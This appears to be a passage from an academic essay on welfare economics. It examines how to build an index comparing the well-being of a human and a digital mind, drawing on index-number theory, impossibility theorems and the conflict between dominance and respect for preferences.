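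Kaplow (2007) argues in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* that all theories that assess people by several kinds of means are open to this objection if they claim to describe an ideal. In general, departing from what such a theory recommends can raise everyone's well-being. He thinks this should also worry people who care mainly about freedom or consent. In the illustration, both parties would readily agree to give up the even split.

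### Fundamental preferences

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm looked for a preference that everybody already shares, instead of averaging different ones. His argument, as Rawls presents it, is that if two people seem to have different preferences, something about them must cause the difference, and we can include that cause in the description of each option. We would then ask whether it is better to have food and be a creature that eats, or to have compute and be a mind that runs on it, rather than simply whether food is better than compute. Once the descriptions include everything that causes disagreement, the argument goes, everyone must rank the options the same way. Kolm called this shared ranking a fundamental preference, and said that if it covered all human beings it would describe human nature.

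A human and a digital mind could agree that a creature that eats is better off with food than without it. But an index also has to compare the life of a well-fed human with that of a well-supplied digital mind. The human and the digital mind judging those lives might rank them differently because of what they themselves are like, and describing each life in more detail would not change that.

Rawls rejected fundamental preferences even for humans. He imagined a society in which some people value gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while others value risk and rivalry. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful, and they share no basis for ranking the two. People who did share a single ranking of all possible lives would have to be ready to give up any conviction or loyalty that kept them from a higher-ranked life. Rawls called them "bare persons". Arrow, who had worked out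 a version of Kolm's idea, was also uneasy, because he felt that reducing someone to a list of qualities denied their individuality.

### Choosing without knowing which mind one will be

The economist John Harsanyi also wanted a shared standpoint, but he based it on the chooser not knowing which position they would hold. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), he asks which society someone would choose if they had an equal chance of occupying any position in it. He argues that a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average utility.

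This method gives a definite answer in the illustration. Suppose a chooser has an equal chance of being the human or the digital mind, and thinks one unit of the digital mind's life is worth *v* units of the human's. If the human gets *h* units of life and the digital mind gets *d*, the average value is (*h* + *vd*)/2, assuming that twice as much life is twice as good. The supply can support 20 units for each of them, or 25 for either one alone.

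Giving everything to the human would add 5 units of human life but remove 20 units of the digital mind's life, which is worthwhile only if *v* is below one quarter. Giving everything to the digital mind is worthwhile only if *v* is above four. If *v* is between one quarter and four, the chooser would pick the original division of 20 units each.

So the chooser can decide with only a rough idea of how the two lives compare. But *v* could well be above four for the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe, and then the human would get nothing. The answer is also more sensitive to *v* if the aim is to make the worse-off party as well off as possible. At *v* = 2, for example, the best division by that standard gives the human 22.2 units and the digital mind 11.1. Nobody can tell which party is better off under the original division without knowing whether *v* is above or below one.

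To estimate *v*, Harsanyi proposes that we imagine ourselves in the other's position, with the other's tastes and background. This relies on his similarity postulate, that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we allow for such differences. He concedes that no observation can test this directly, but argues that we already rely on the same postulate when we assume that other people are conscious. He thinks it would be illogical to accept it there and reject it when comparing how much two people enjoy a good dinner.

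His defence depends on what he calls the great basic similarity among human beings. A digital mind closely modelled on a human brain might be similar enough, but one designed for a different purpose might not be. Even if such a mind has interests that count, an hour of computation may not matter as much to it as a good dinner does to a human.

Choosing behind a veil of ignorance may not even produce agreement. Arrow credits Rawls with the point that choosers may have different utility functions and so maximise different averages. If the human thought *v* was one tenth and the digital mind thought it was ten, each would give everything to its own kind, even though both were trying to be impartial.

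### Combining rankings of whole lives

In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) consider what to do about disagreements like this. An extended preference is a preference about being a particular individual in a particular situation. For example, Agnes might prefer being Agnes eating meat to being Brandon eating meat. A full ranking of such options compares the well-being of different individuals, so if everyone had the same ranking, we could use it for the index. Since people's rankings probably differ, Greaves and Lederman look for a rule that combines them.

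Under one possible rule, a position is at least as good as another only if everyone ranks it at least as high. This makes almost all lives incomparable. If even one person considered education harmful, more education would not count as an improvement, even with everything else equal.

Greaves and Lederman prove that many less demanding rules have a similar defect. Their theorem applies to rules that meet these main conditions:

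- If everyone prefers one position to another, the combined ranking does too.
- If the combined ranking places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
- How it ranks two positions depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule treats individuals alike, although it may give each of them the same extra say about their own life.
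- The rule can handle a wide range of different preferences.

Under any such rule, if one individual prefers A to B, the combined ranking cannot place B above A. Greaves and Lederman call these rules "spineless". So a single human who would rather be a starving human than any digital mind could stop the index from ranking a flourishing digital mind above a starving human.

The proof resembles that of Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, but it does not require the combined ranking to cover every pair of positions. If a group can get its way about one pair when everybody else disagrees, the second and third conditions extend its power to every other pair. It follows that there is exactly one group whose members decide whenever they agree and each have a veto. Since the rule treats individuals alike, that group must include everyone.

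Greaves and Lederman consider three responses. One is to deny that preferences could vary so widely, but that would require calling some preferences irrational because of their content, which conflicts with the aim of basing well-being on preferences. Another is to let "better than" be intransitive, which they find deeply unattractive. They recommend the third, giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, because they know of no good argument for it in this setting. Voting rules that violate it may encourage people to vote dishonestly, but that concern doesn't apply here because nobody is voting.

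A familiar rule of this kind is the Borda count, which gives each position points for its place in each individual's ranking and adds them up. Greaves and Lederman doubt that it helps, because if places in different individuals' rankings are comparable, we could compare places in their ordinary preferences and would not need extended ones. They find the Kemeny–Young rule more promising. It selects the combined ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the individuals' rankings, counting one disagreement each time an individual orders a pair of positions the other way.

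Suppose we use this rule to combine the rankings of one human and one digital mind over four positions: being a human with 25 or 20 units of life, and being a digital mind with 25 or 20. Each prefers both positions of its own kind to both of the other kind. They agree that 25 units are better than 20 within each kind, but disagree about the other four pairs. Any combined ranking must contradict one of them on each of those pairs, so the six rankings that put 25 above 20 within each kind tie for first place. If a second human joins and agrees with the first, their ranking wins outright, and both human positions come above both digital ones. Adding a second digital mind instead would have the opposite result.

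Greaves and Lederman do not recommend the rule in this form, because it leaves out how strongly each individual prefers one position to another. They suggest looking for a version that includes strength, though they have not found one. Such a version would also need a way to compare the strength of a human's preferences with that of a digital mind's. Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences face other, fatal problems as well.

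## Taking the weights from prices

Economists who compare incomes between countries weight goods by their market prices, as GDP does, so nobody has to rank whole lives or decide how important each good is. Prices are public, and they reflect preferences to some extent, because people stop buying a good once the next unit costs more than it is worth to them.

Prices also deal with the problem of units. If we measure compute in units a third of the size, each unit costs a third as much, so the value of the digital mind's compute stays the same.

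But prices depend on who has money to spend. Suppose the human and the digital mind live in separate economies. In the human's economy, where most buyers are human, a unit of living space or food costs 2 and a unit of compute or storage costs 1. In the digital mind's economy, where most buyers are digital, a unit of living space costs 1, food 0.5, compute 4 and storage 2. The human still holds 80 units each of living space and food and 20 each of compute and storage, and the digital mind still holds 20 units of living space, no food, 80 units of compute and 40 of storage.

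| Prices used | Value of the human's bundle | Value of the digital mind's bundle | Human's value ÷ digital mind's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human economy (2, 2, 1, 1) | 360 | 160 | 2.25 |
| Mostly digital economy (1, 0.5, 4, 2) | 240 | 420 | 0.57 |

The human's bundle is worth more than twice as much as the digital mind's at one set of prices, and little more than half as much at the other.

### Three formulas

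Economists call this the index-number problem. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, cite a proof by Eichhorn that, with two or more goods, we can't give every economy a price level and every bundle a quantity level so that multiplying the two always gives the bundle's value. If we could, the price level would cancel out when we divided one bundle's value by the other's, and the last column of the table would have the same number in both rows, which it doesn't.

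Economists therefore look for a formula that compares two bundles directly, using the prices each party faces. Call the party we compare against party 0 and the other party 1, and write *p*·*q* for the value of bundle *q* at prices *p*. The best-known formulas are:

- Laspeyres quantity index = *p*₀·*q*₁ / *p*₀·*q*₀, which values both bundles at party 0's prices
- Paasche quantity index = *p*₁·*q*₁ / *p*₁·*q*₀, which values both at party 1's prices
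- Fisher quantity index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche), the geometric average of the two.

With the digital mind as party 0, the Laspeyres index is 240/420 = 0.57 and the Paasche index is 360/160 = 2.25. The Fisher index is 1.13, so the human is 13% ahead.

With an ordinary average of the two indexes, who comes out ahead can depend on which party we label party 0. The average of 0.57 and 2.25 is 1.41, which puts the human 41% ahead. If we make the human party 0 instead, the indexes become 0.44 and 1.75, and their average of 1.10 puts the digital mind 10% ahead. The Fisher index avoids this because it uses a geometric average. Swapping the parties turns 1.13 into 1/1.13, so the human stays 13% ahead.

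Diewert and Shimizu list 21 tests that a formula for comparing two situations might have to pass. For example, swapping the parties should invert the result, and changing the units should not affect it. The Fisher formula is the only one that passes all 21 tests.

Fisher's formula also fixes a problem with the previous section's averaged weights, which depended on the length of each mind's unit of life. If we again use each party's needs as weights but combine the two comparisons with Fisher's formula, the human is 27% ahead whatever the length of the units. This is because tripling all the digital mind's weights triples both bundles' scores under those weights, so their ratio stays the same.

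### What the 13% means

The 13% figure is a compromise between two ratios that differ by a factor of nearly four. It does not mean that the human has 13% more life or is 13% better off, because the two lives still have no common unit.

The compromise is also sensitive to prices. If compute cost 2 instead of 1 in the mostly human economy, perhaps because of a fire at a chip factory, the digital mind would be 5% ahead, although neither party had gained or lost anything.

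The 21 tests also assume that every quantity is positive, but the digital mind has no food. Diewert (1999), in *Axiomatic and Economic Approaches to International Comparisons*, suggests pricing a good that a country does not consume at the lowest price at which its buyers would go without it. For a digital mind that price is zero. Food costs 0.5 in the mostly digital economy only because a few humans there buy it. Setting the price of food to zero shrinks the human's lead from 13% to under 4%, so most of the lead comes from a small minority's demand for food.

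### When prices measure welfare

We can still infer something about what each party wants from prices. The human spent 360 but could have bought the digital mind's bundle for 160, so the human presumably prefers their own. The digital mind spent 420 but could have bought the human's bundle for 240, so it presumably prefers its own too. Both conclusions match the preferences in the illustration. The two rows of the table conflict only if we use them to judge who has more.

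No single preference ordering could explain both purchases, because it would have to rank each bundle above the other. This is a serious problem for the economic approach to index numbers, which began with the Soviet economist A. A. Konüs in 1924. Konüs asked how much it would cost to reach the same standard of living at different prices. That question has a clear meaning for one household with settled tastes, but to compare whole economies, economists usually assume that every household in them has the same tastes. Konüs and his colleague Byushgens showed in 1926 that Fisher's price index exactly equals the true change in the cost of living when buyers share tastes of a certain mathematical form.

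The economic approach usually adds an assumption of proportional tastes, or homothetic preferences. If someone likes two bundles equally, they still like them equally after both are doubled. At given prices, rich and poor buyers with the same proportional tastes therefore buy goods in the same ratio, but real rich and poor households buy them in different ratios. Suppose a poor family spends half its income on food and a rich one spends a tenth. If food doubles in price and neither family changes what it buys, the poor family's costs rise by 50% and the rich family's by 10%, so the size of the rise depends on whose standard of living we take as the base. Samuelson and Swamy explained in 1974 how proportional tastes remove this dependence. Diewert and Shimizu concede that the assumptions are rather strong and that many price statisticians reject the approach as unrealistic.

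In the illustration, the human and the digital mind both have proportional tastes, because fixed-proportion needs are of this kind. What they lack is a shared preference ordering, and the effect on the cost of living is large:

| Cost of one unit of life | Mostly human economy | Mostly digital economy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 18 | 12 |
| Digital mind | 8 | 21 |

Moving from the mostly human economy to the mostly digital one would cut the human's cost of living by a third but multiply the digital mind's by more than two and a half, so no single price index could be right for both.

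Comparing budgets makes the problem worse. With the digital mind's 420 to spend in the mostly digital economy, the human could buy 35 units of life instead of 20. With the human's 360 in the mostly human economy, the digital mind could buy 45 units instead of 20. So judged by the tastes of either one, the other is richer. Each prefers its own bundle but would rather have the other's budget at the other's prices, because what each needs is cheaper where few others want it.

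### Adding a third party

Fisher's index gives one answer for two parties, but its answers can contradict one another when there are three. Suppose a second human holds the same bundle as the first but lives in the mostly digital economy. The index rates the two humans equal, as it should. But it puts the first human 13% ahead of the digital mind and the second human behind it. The second human and the digital mind face the same prices, at which their bundles are worth 240 and 420, so the digital mind is 75% ahead of the second human.

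Irving Fisher, the economist who championed the formula, knew that it could be inconsistent in this way. He thought that only constant weights could guarantee agreement between direct and indirect comparisons. He rejected constant weights because, in his view, comparing the United States with England requires different weights from comparing it with France.

In 2002 Matthijs van Veelen proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to Fisher's formula. Van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, considers any method that takes the prices and quantities of all the parties and gives each party a number. He asks for four things:

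- **Weak continuity.** If one party ranks above another, it still does after a small enough change in anyone's prices or quantities.
- **Dependence on prices.** Prices make a difference to the ranking in at least some cases, so that a method using quantities alone could not always reproduce it.
- **Dominance.** A party with more of every good ranks higher.
- **Independence of third parties.** How two parties rank against each other depends only on their own prices and quantities.

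No method meets all four conditions when there are at least two goods and at least three parties. The theorem allows quantities of zero, so it covers a digital mind whose bundle contains no food. It applies even if the method only has to rank the parties, without measuring the gaps between them.

The proof starts by assuming that some method meets weak continuity, dominance and independence, and shows that prices then cannot matter. Call a party's prices and bundle together its situation. By independence, the order of two parties does not depend on anyone else's situation. It also cannot depend on which party is in which situation. Suppose Ann, in situation X, ranked at least as high as Ben when he was in situation Y, but lower than Cara when she was in Y. If Ben and Cara were both in Y, Cara would rank above Ann and Ann at least as high as Ben, so Cara would rank above Ben. By weak continuity,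 we could then give Ben slightly more of every good and he would still rank below Cara. But dominance requires him to rank above her. So there must be one ranking of all situations, whoever is in them.

The two humans with identical bundles and different prices must tie. If the method ranked the first above the second, we could again give the second slightly more of everything without changing the order. The first would then rank above someone with more of everything, which dominance forbids. The same argument rules out ranking the second above the first. Since this holds for any bundle and any two sets of prices, prices never affect the ranking.

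The first part of the proof needs a third party, so it does not apply when there are only two. Van Veelen notes that Fisher's index meets all four conditions in that case. Balk (2001), in *Aggregation Methods in International Comparisons*, gives a shorter argument for indexes that measure how far ahead one party is. If each ratio depends only on the two parties being compared, and the ratios agree when chained through a third party, then each party must have a score that depends only on its own prices and bundle. Identical bundles should give a ratio of 1 at any prices, so the scores cannot depend on prices.

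### What each escape gives up

Any method has to break at least one of the conditions. The simplest option is to ignore actual prices and apply the same fixed weights to everybody. This is consistent, but it again raises the question of who sets the weights. Van Veelen wants prices to matter because, without them, one person's guess about the weights is as good as another's, even a guess that gives a car no more weight than a tyre.

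A method can instead violate dominance by valuing each bundle at its owner's local prices and converting the totals at market exchange rates, as ordinary GDP comparisons do. A party can then rank higher just because its goods are expensive. If the two economies share a currency, the first human's bundle is worth 360 and the second's 240. If the second human had a fifth more of every good, their bundle would be worth 288, still less than the first's.

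Giving up weak continuity gains very little. Van Veelen's example ranks parties by fixed weights and uses their actual prices only to break ties, so prices hardly ever affect the ranking.

Most methods that statisticians have proposed give up independence of third parties. The Geary–Khamis method, which Roy Geary proposed in 1958 and Salem Khamis later popularised, values every bundle at one set of "international" prices. A good's international price is an average of its local prices, each adjusted for the general price level of its economy and weighted by how much of the good that economy uses. An economy's general price level also depends on the international prices, so statisticians have to solve for both at once.

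This method respects dominance, because it values everyone's goods at the same prices. But its international prices move towards those of the largest economy, which would matter a great deal for minds that can be copied. With only the first human and one digital mind, the Geary–Khamis method puts the human 49% ahead. With ten digital minds, each with the same bundle and prices as before, it puts each of them 3% ahead of the human. Copying the digital mind would raise its measured standard of living relative to the human's without giving it anything.

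The main alternative is the GEKS method, named after Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc. It calculates Fisher's index for each pair of parties, then averages the direct comparison with the indirect ones. Between the first human and the digital mind, the direct ratio is 1.13, and the indirect ratio through the second human is 1 × 0.57 = 0.57. GEKS counts the direct ratio twice, once for each of the two parties, so the geometric average of the three numbers is 0.90. The digital mind is now 11% ahead, although the direct comparison put the first human ahead.

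GEKS always gives results that agree with one another, but it breaks dominance as well as independence, as van Veelen points out in a footnote. In the example, it puts the first human 26% ahead of the second, although their bundles are identical. If the second human had 20% more of every good, the first would still be about 5% ahead.

Here are the results for all three parties, setting the first human's score to 100:

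| Method | Condition it breaks | First human | Second human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (2, 2, 1, 1) | Dependence on prices | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Local prices, one currency | Dominance | 100 | 67 | 117 |
| Geary–Khamis | Independence of third parties | 100 | 100 | 117 |
| GEKS | Dominance and independence of third parties | 100 | 80 | 111 |

Longer lists of tests haven't identified a best method either. Diewert compared ten methods using twelve tests and found that none passed them all. Balk reached the same result for fifteen methods with a similar list. Diewert concluded that one has to decide which tests matter most.

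Dominance looks the hardest of van Veelen's conditions to give up, although it can conflict with respect for preferences once parties have different tastes. Independence looks easier to give up for countries than for minds. A statistician can accept that adding Japan slightly changes the comparison between France and Germany, but it would be much stranger for a digital mind to lose its claim to more compute because an unrelated party had been added to the comparison.

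### How the World Bank chooses

The largest exercise of this kind is the International Comparison Program, which compares prices and real spending around the world. In its 2021 round, 176 economies took part. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, the programme uses GEKS to combine broad categories of spending so that direct and indirect comparisons agree and the choice of base country does not affect the results. The programme also treats economies equally whatever their size.

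The World Bank rejects methods like Geary–Khamis, which would make categories of spending add up to the total, because they give more weight to the prices of large, rich economies. Things that are cheap in poor countries, such as haircuts, are then valued at closer to rich countries' prices, which makes poor countries look richer than they are. This error would be especially harmful because measuring poverty is one of the programme's main uses.

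In return, the World Bank accepts that adding or removing an economy can change the comparison between two others. It limits the effect by keeping the results within each region fixed when it combines the regions. If France and Germany are in one region, adding or removing an economy in another region can't change the comparison between France and Germany.

These are sensible choices for measuring poverty, but they would not be neutral between humans and digital minds. Weighting each economy equally protects a small human economy from a huge digital one. But it also gives a billion digital minds in one economy no more influence than a few thousand humans in another, and the digital minds might gain influence by splitting their economy in two. Balk lists GEKS among the methods that can give different results when a country is divided into provinces with the same prices.

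### Can shared tastes avoid the theorem?

In 1997 Steve Dowrick and John Quiggin published a result that seemed to get around van Veelen's later theorem. They extended Fisher's index to many countries while keeping a range of its attractive properties, using revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they could have bought and didn't. *Multilateral Indices* (Quiggin and van Veelen, 2007) examines why the two results seem to conflict.

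The explanation appears to be what each approach assumes about tastes. Van Veelen and van der Weide (2008), in *A note on different approaches to index number theory*, argue that the axiomatic approach, which relies on tests, differs from the economic approach over whether all buyers are trying to maximise the same utility function. They reject the usual account, that only the economic approach assumes buyers choose what is best for them. Diewert and Hill (2009), in *Comment on Different Approaches to Index Number Theory*, raise a separate objection, that van Veelen and van der Weide define "true" and "exact" indexes in non-standard ways.

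Assuming a shared utility function helps because it rules out the cases van Veelen's proof relies on, in which people hold the same bundle at very different prices. His theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible combination of prices and bundles. But if everybody had the same smooth preferences and bought what they liked best, a given bundle with some of every good would be consistent with only one set of relative prices. Neary (1997), in *True Multilateral Indexes for International Comparisons of Purchasing Power and Real Income*, similarly finds that the good properties of Fisher-based methods extend to comparisons of many countries only when tastes are proportional.

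We cannot assume that the human and the digital mind share a utility function, because their purchases already show that they do not share a preference ordering. That assumption may be a tolerable approximation for France and Germany, where people buy broadly similar things.

### A standard from outside the data

Irving Fisher regarded the choice of a formula as a matter of measurement. "To determine the pressure of steam, we do not take a popular vote," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Reddy and Plener's *The Choice of Index Number* (2006). Reddy and Plener argue that the comparison is misleading. An index of living costs has to measure the cost of something, and no formula can determine what that should be.

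They support this with a theorem about price indexes for three or more economies. They ask for four properties:

- Whatever the data, there is some standard of living for which the index gives the relative cost in each economy.
- The comparison of two economies depends only on their own data.
- Only the data matter, and not which economy they come from. Reddy and Plener call this anonymity.
- Direct and indirect comparisons agree.

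An index has all four properties if and only if all its values can be explained by a single standard of living that was fixed before anyone looked at the data.

Proving that a fixed standard gives all four properties is easy. To prove the converse, Reddy and Plener hold one economy's data constant, vary another's, and show that the index can then depend only on the second economy's prices. If two economies had the same prices but different index numbers, people with budgets in proportion to those numbers could not be equally well off, since one could buy more of everything than the other. As prices vary, the index must behave exactly like the lowest cost of reaching some standard of living, and the standard can be worked out from those costs. Because direct and indirect comparisons agree, the standard is the same whichever economy they start from.

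The illustration has two obvious candidates for the standard. If it is one unit of the human's life, the mostly human economy is 50% more expensive than the mostly digital one (18 against 12). If it is one unit of the digital mind's life, the mostly human economy is 62% cheaper (8 against 21). Both standards give consistent indexes, and there is no reason in the prices to choose one over the other.

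The standard need not match anyone's preferences, either. Reddy and Plener imagine two drug addicts who face different prices for food and cocaine. An economist might use the addicts' own tastes to predict what they will buy, but use a different standard to judge how well they are living. Reddy and Plener think such judgements should usually take account of what people value, but that deferring to it completely is a moral position that needs its own defence.

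Reddy and Plener extend their theorem to indices that only have to work for a narrower range of data, rather than for all conceivable data, provided that prices can vary continuously within some range and that any economy's data can be combined with any other's. But they accept that if everybody really shares the same proportional tastes, a suitable formula will behave as though it had a fixed standard.

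An index can also let the standard change with the data, and it would have to do so to respect different preferences. Reddy and Plener say that comparing results based on different standards then requires a further criterion for when two standards represent the same level of well-being. For the human and the digital mind, this would be a rule about how many units of one's life equal one unit of the other's. Prices cannot supply this rule, which Harsanyi's chooser also needed.

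Reddy and Plener themselves have doubts about anonymity. It means that an index cannot depend on anything about people except their prices and quantities, which excludes their age, their health and how their bodies use what they consume. An index for a human and a digital mind would therefore not depend on which of them needs to eat.

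## Testing an index: having more against getting what one prefers

We can also test an index, wherever its weights come from, by asking whether it satisfies both dominance and respect for preferences, as it should. No index can satisfy both if two minds want different mixes of goods, even though dominance needs no weights and respect for preferences involves comparing a mind only with itself.

Two goods are enough to show why. Write (10, 1) for a bundle of 10 units of living space and 1 of compute. Suppose the human would give up 4 units of compute for one more unit of living space, and the digital mind would give up 4 units of living space for one more unit of compute. (Both now trade at constant rates, unlike the minds with fixed-proportion needs in the four-goods illustration.) The human then ranks bundles by 4 × space + compute, and the digital mind by space + 4 × compute:

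| Bundle (space, compute) | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 41 | 14 |
| (2, 11) | 19 | 46 |
| (1, 10) | 14 | 41 |
| (11, 2) | 46 | 19 |

Each column shows only one mind's order of preference, so a 41 for the human does not mean the same as a 41 for the digital mind.

Now suppose the human holds (10, 1) and the digital mind holds (1, 10). The human prefers (10, 1) to (2, 11), which has more space and more compute than the digital mind's bundle, so the human should rank above the digital mind. But the digital mind prefers (1, 10) to (11, 2), which has more space and more compute than the human's bundle, so the digital mind should rank above the human.

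Together, the two arguments form a circle:

- The human with (2, 11) ranks above the digital mind with (1, 10), by dominance.
- The digital mind ranks higher with (1, 10) than with (11, 2), because it prefers (1, 10).
- The digital mind with (11, 2) ranks above the human with (10, 1), by dominance.
- The human ranks higher with (10, 1) than with (2, 11), because the human prefers (10, 1).

No set of numbers fits this circle, because the human's score with (2, 11) would have to be higher than itself.

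The same thing happens with four goods and fixed-proportion needs. Suppose the human has one unit more of every good than the digital mind has in the original division: 21 units of living space, 1 of food, 81 of compute and 41 of storage. With so little food, the human gets a quarter of a unit of life, one-eightieth of the original amount. Dominance still ranks this human above the digital mind, which has its full 20 units of life. The rest of the circle follows as before. The digital mind prefers its own bundle to one with a unit more of every good than the human originally had, and the human prefers the original bundle to the new one, which brings near-starvation.

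*Liberal Resourcism* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2013) shows that it is also inconsistent to repair the index by treating a human and a digital mind as equally well off whenever neither has more of everything. This would make a human with (10, 1) equal to a digital mind with (1, 10), but that human ranks above a human with (2, 11), who ranks above the digital mind.

### How weak the principles can be

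Tungodden and Vallentyne also try weakening dominance to allow ties, so that a mind with more of every good must rank at least as high as a mind with less. The circle remains a contradiction, because each mind still strictly prefers one of its two bundles.

Requiring only that two minds with the same bundle tie, and no longer comparing different bundles, fails as well. The human with (10, 1) ranks above the human with (2, 11), who ties with the digital mind with (2, 11). That digital mind ranks above the digital mind with (10, 1), which ties with the human with (10, 1). The human with (10, 1) would therefore rank above themselves, which is impossible.

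The requirement about preferences can also be very weak, since it is enough that two minds could disagree about which of two bundles they prefer. We can turn any such disagreement into a circle by making one bundle slightly smaller and the other slightly larger, keeping both changes too small to alter either mind's preference. This step assumes that preferences are continuous. It could fail for someone who gave health absolute priority over money, because even a tiny loss of health would then outweigh any gain in money. Tungodden and Vallentyne find such priorities implausible.

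### A conflict with several proofs

Researchers found this conflict through several arguments, and the earlier ones assumed more. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), Allan Gibbard complained that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing his index. Gibbard proposed a version of the difference principle that replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects, which leaves some pairs unranked.

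Fleurbaey reports that Gibbard and two later pairs of researchers derived the conflict for rankings of whole divisions of goods, and that all of them added a preference for equality. They assumed that if one person has more of every good than another, a transfer from the first to the second improves society as long as the first still has more of every good afterwards. Fleurbaey regrets this addition, because someone could accept dominance without caring about equality.

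Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that this assumption conflicts with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer a change that everybody prefers. The conflict arises whenever two people have different preferences, even among divisions that differ only slightly, so restricting the ranking to small reforms doesn't avoid it.

They prove a similar result for a principle that goes back to Patrick Suppes. Under this principle, one division is at least as good as another if it gives everyone at least as much of everything, possibly after a reshuffle of who gets which bundle. Compare these two divisions:

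| | Human | Digital mind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | (2, 11) | (11, 2) | (13, 13) |
| Second division | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | (11, 11) |

The first division is at least as good as the second according to Suppes's principle, because (2, 11) contains more of both goods than (1, 10), and (11, 2) contains more of both than (10, 1). But the human and the digital mind both prefer the second, although it uses fewer resources, because the first gives each of them mostly what the other wants. They could both gain by swapping bundles in the first division, but under the principle a swap makes no difference.

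The assumption about equality is slightly less problematic. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that it is compatible with the Pareto principle if only two parties share a fixed supply, because neither an equalising transfer nor a change that both parties want can reverse which of them has more of everything. With three or more parties, the two conflict.

Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, considered Amartya Sen's proposal to compare people only when all the relevant sets of weights rank them the same way. They proved that even this approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has the same preferences. They had circulated the result in 1998 as *The indexing impasse*.

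Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, returned to the conflict as it arises in comparisons between individuals. They replaced full respect for preferences with "minimal relativism", which requires only minimal respect for differences between individuals' evaluations or between the norms of communities. Minimal relativism still conflicts with a weak form of dominance.

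The same conflict can arise within a single mind. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, extended it to any decision in which someone compares options on a few main attributes and ranks them according to context when those attributes favor different options. One of their examples, taken from a paper by Hare, is a car buyer who cares about comfort and style. The buyer gives comfort more weight when comparing two Mercedes and style more weight when comparing two Bentleys, but always prefers a car that is better on both.

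With the numbers from the first table, the comparisons for this buyer form a cycle. Writing comfort first and style second, a (2, 11) Mercedes beats a (1, 10) Bentley on both attributes. The buyer prefers that Bentley to an (11, 2) Bentley, which beats a (10, 1) Mercedes on both attributes. And the buyer prefers the (10, 1) Mercedes to the (2, 11) Mercedes. Whether someone is a human or a digital mind affects an index in the same way that the make of the car affects this buyer.

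This means an index cannot apply dominance wherever it gives an answer and consult preferences only in the remaining cases, though that may be the most natural procedure. Fleurbaey and Trannoy find the same problem when ranking whole divisions, where the ranking is cyclic whether we give priority to the Pareto principle or to the assumption about equality.

### When both principles can hold

Fleurbaey removed the assumption about equality and stated the conflict as a condition on the index itself. His Theorem 5 concerns an index that satisfies dominance within some collection of bundles and respects the preferences of some group of minds. It can do both only if every mind in the group ranks all the bundles in the collection in the same order. (The theorem excludes collections that consist of a few scattered points.)

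Agreeing that more is better is not enough for dominance to apply to every bundle. In the two-goods example, the human and the digital mind both want more space and more compute, and disagree only about how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. They would have to agree about that too, which means having identical preference orderings.

We can also start from the opposite requirement, that the index respect any preferences a mind might have. Dominance can then apply only within what Fleurbaey calls a thin set of bundles. Of any two bundles in a thin set, one has at least as much of every good as the other. A thin set could contain (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), but not both (10, 1) and (1, 10). Minds that want more of everything all rank the bundles in a thin set in the same order, and a method that measures each mind against a reference bundle uses this agreement.

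### The case for giving up dominance

Fleurbaey would keep respect for preferences and give up dominance as a general rule. A mind can have more of everything than another and still be far from the mix it wants. The human with (2, 11) has more than the digital mind with (1, 10), but would rather have (5, 0), which is less than half as much space and compute in total. The digital mind would find (5, 0) far worse than what it has. Because such a small bundle would improve the human's situation, Fleurbaey doubts that the amounts alone show the human is better off.

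Tungodden and Vallentyne go further and argue that dominance is not neutral between different ideas of a good life. One person might have 100 oranges and 1 apple but care almost only about apples, while another has 99 oranges and no apples but cares almost only about oranges. Dominance ranks the apple-lover higher. They say this favours the orange-lover's idea of a good life, because the apple-lover has hardly any of what matters to them.

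Dominance leads to the same contradiction when we compare the options each mind can choose from instead of what it holds. Fleurbaey shows this by extending Theorem 5 to sets of options, though he accepts that a badly composed set is less harmful than a badly composed bundle, because it still leaves some choice. Some economists of the Chicago school held that two people who choose from the same set of options are equally well off, whatever they choose. But a shop with plenty of compute and hardly any food would offer a human and a digital mind the same options, and the human might starve.

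### The case for keeping it

One objection to giving up dominance is that principles of justice should rely on facts that everyone can check, and it is easier to check how much compute a mind has than how much it wants. Tungodden and Vallentyne doubt that the basic principles have to meet this standard. They also reply that respecting preferences requires knowing only how each individual ranks the bundles, which others can infer from behaviour. For example, someone who buys apples when oranges cost the same probably prefers apples. Brain scans may one day provide further evidence.

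This reply is less convincing for digital minds. A company that would profit from a larger compute allocation might design its digital minds to ask for more compute and to behave consistently as if they wanted it.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy think dominance is still useful when preferences are unknown, or when it would be wrong to rely on them. Many countries have no market for postgraduate education, so economists cannot see how much people there would give up to get it. In the trade in human kidneys, prices are some evidence of what the poorest people would accept for a kidney, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt that an assessment of welfare should use that information. Both problems could arise with digital minds. We might have no record of how a new kind of mind trades one good for another, or we might know its preferences but object to how someone instilled them.

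In *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, Pattanaik and Xu (2024) list reasons why satisfying someone's preferences may not make them better off. People spend billions of dollars on dietary supplements that often do little for their health. Others believe in regular exercise but watch television instead. Members of disadvantaged groups sometimes learn to want less to avoid constant disappointment. If a human has adapted to hunger in this way, or engineers have made a digital mind content with little compute, an index based on their preferences will understate the harm.

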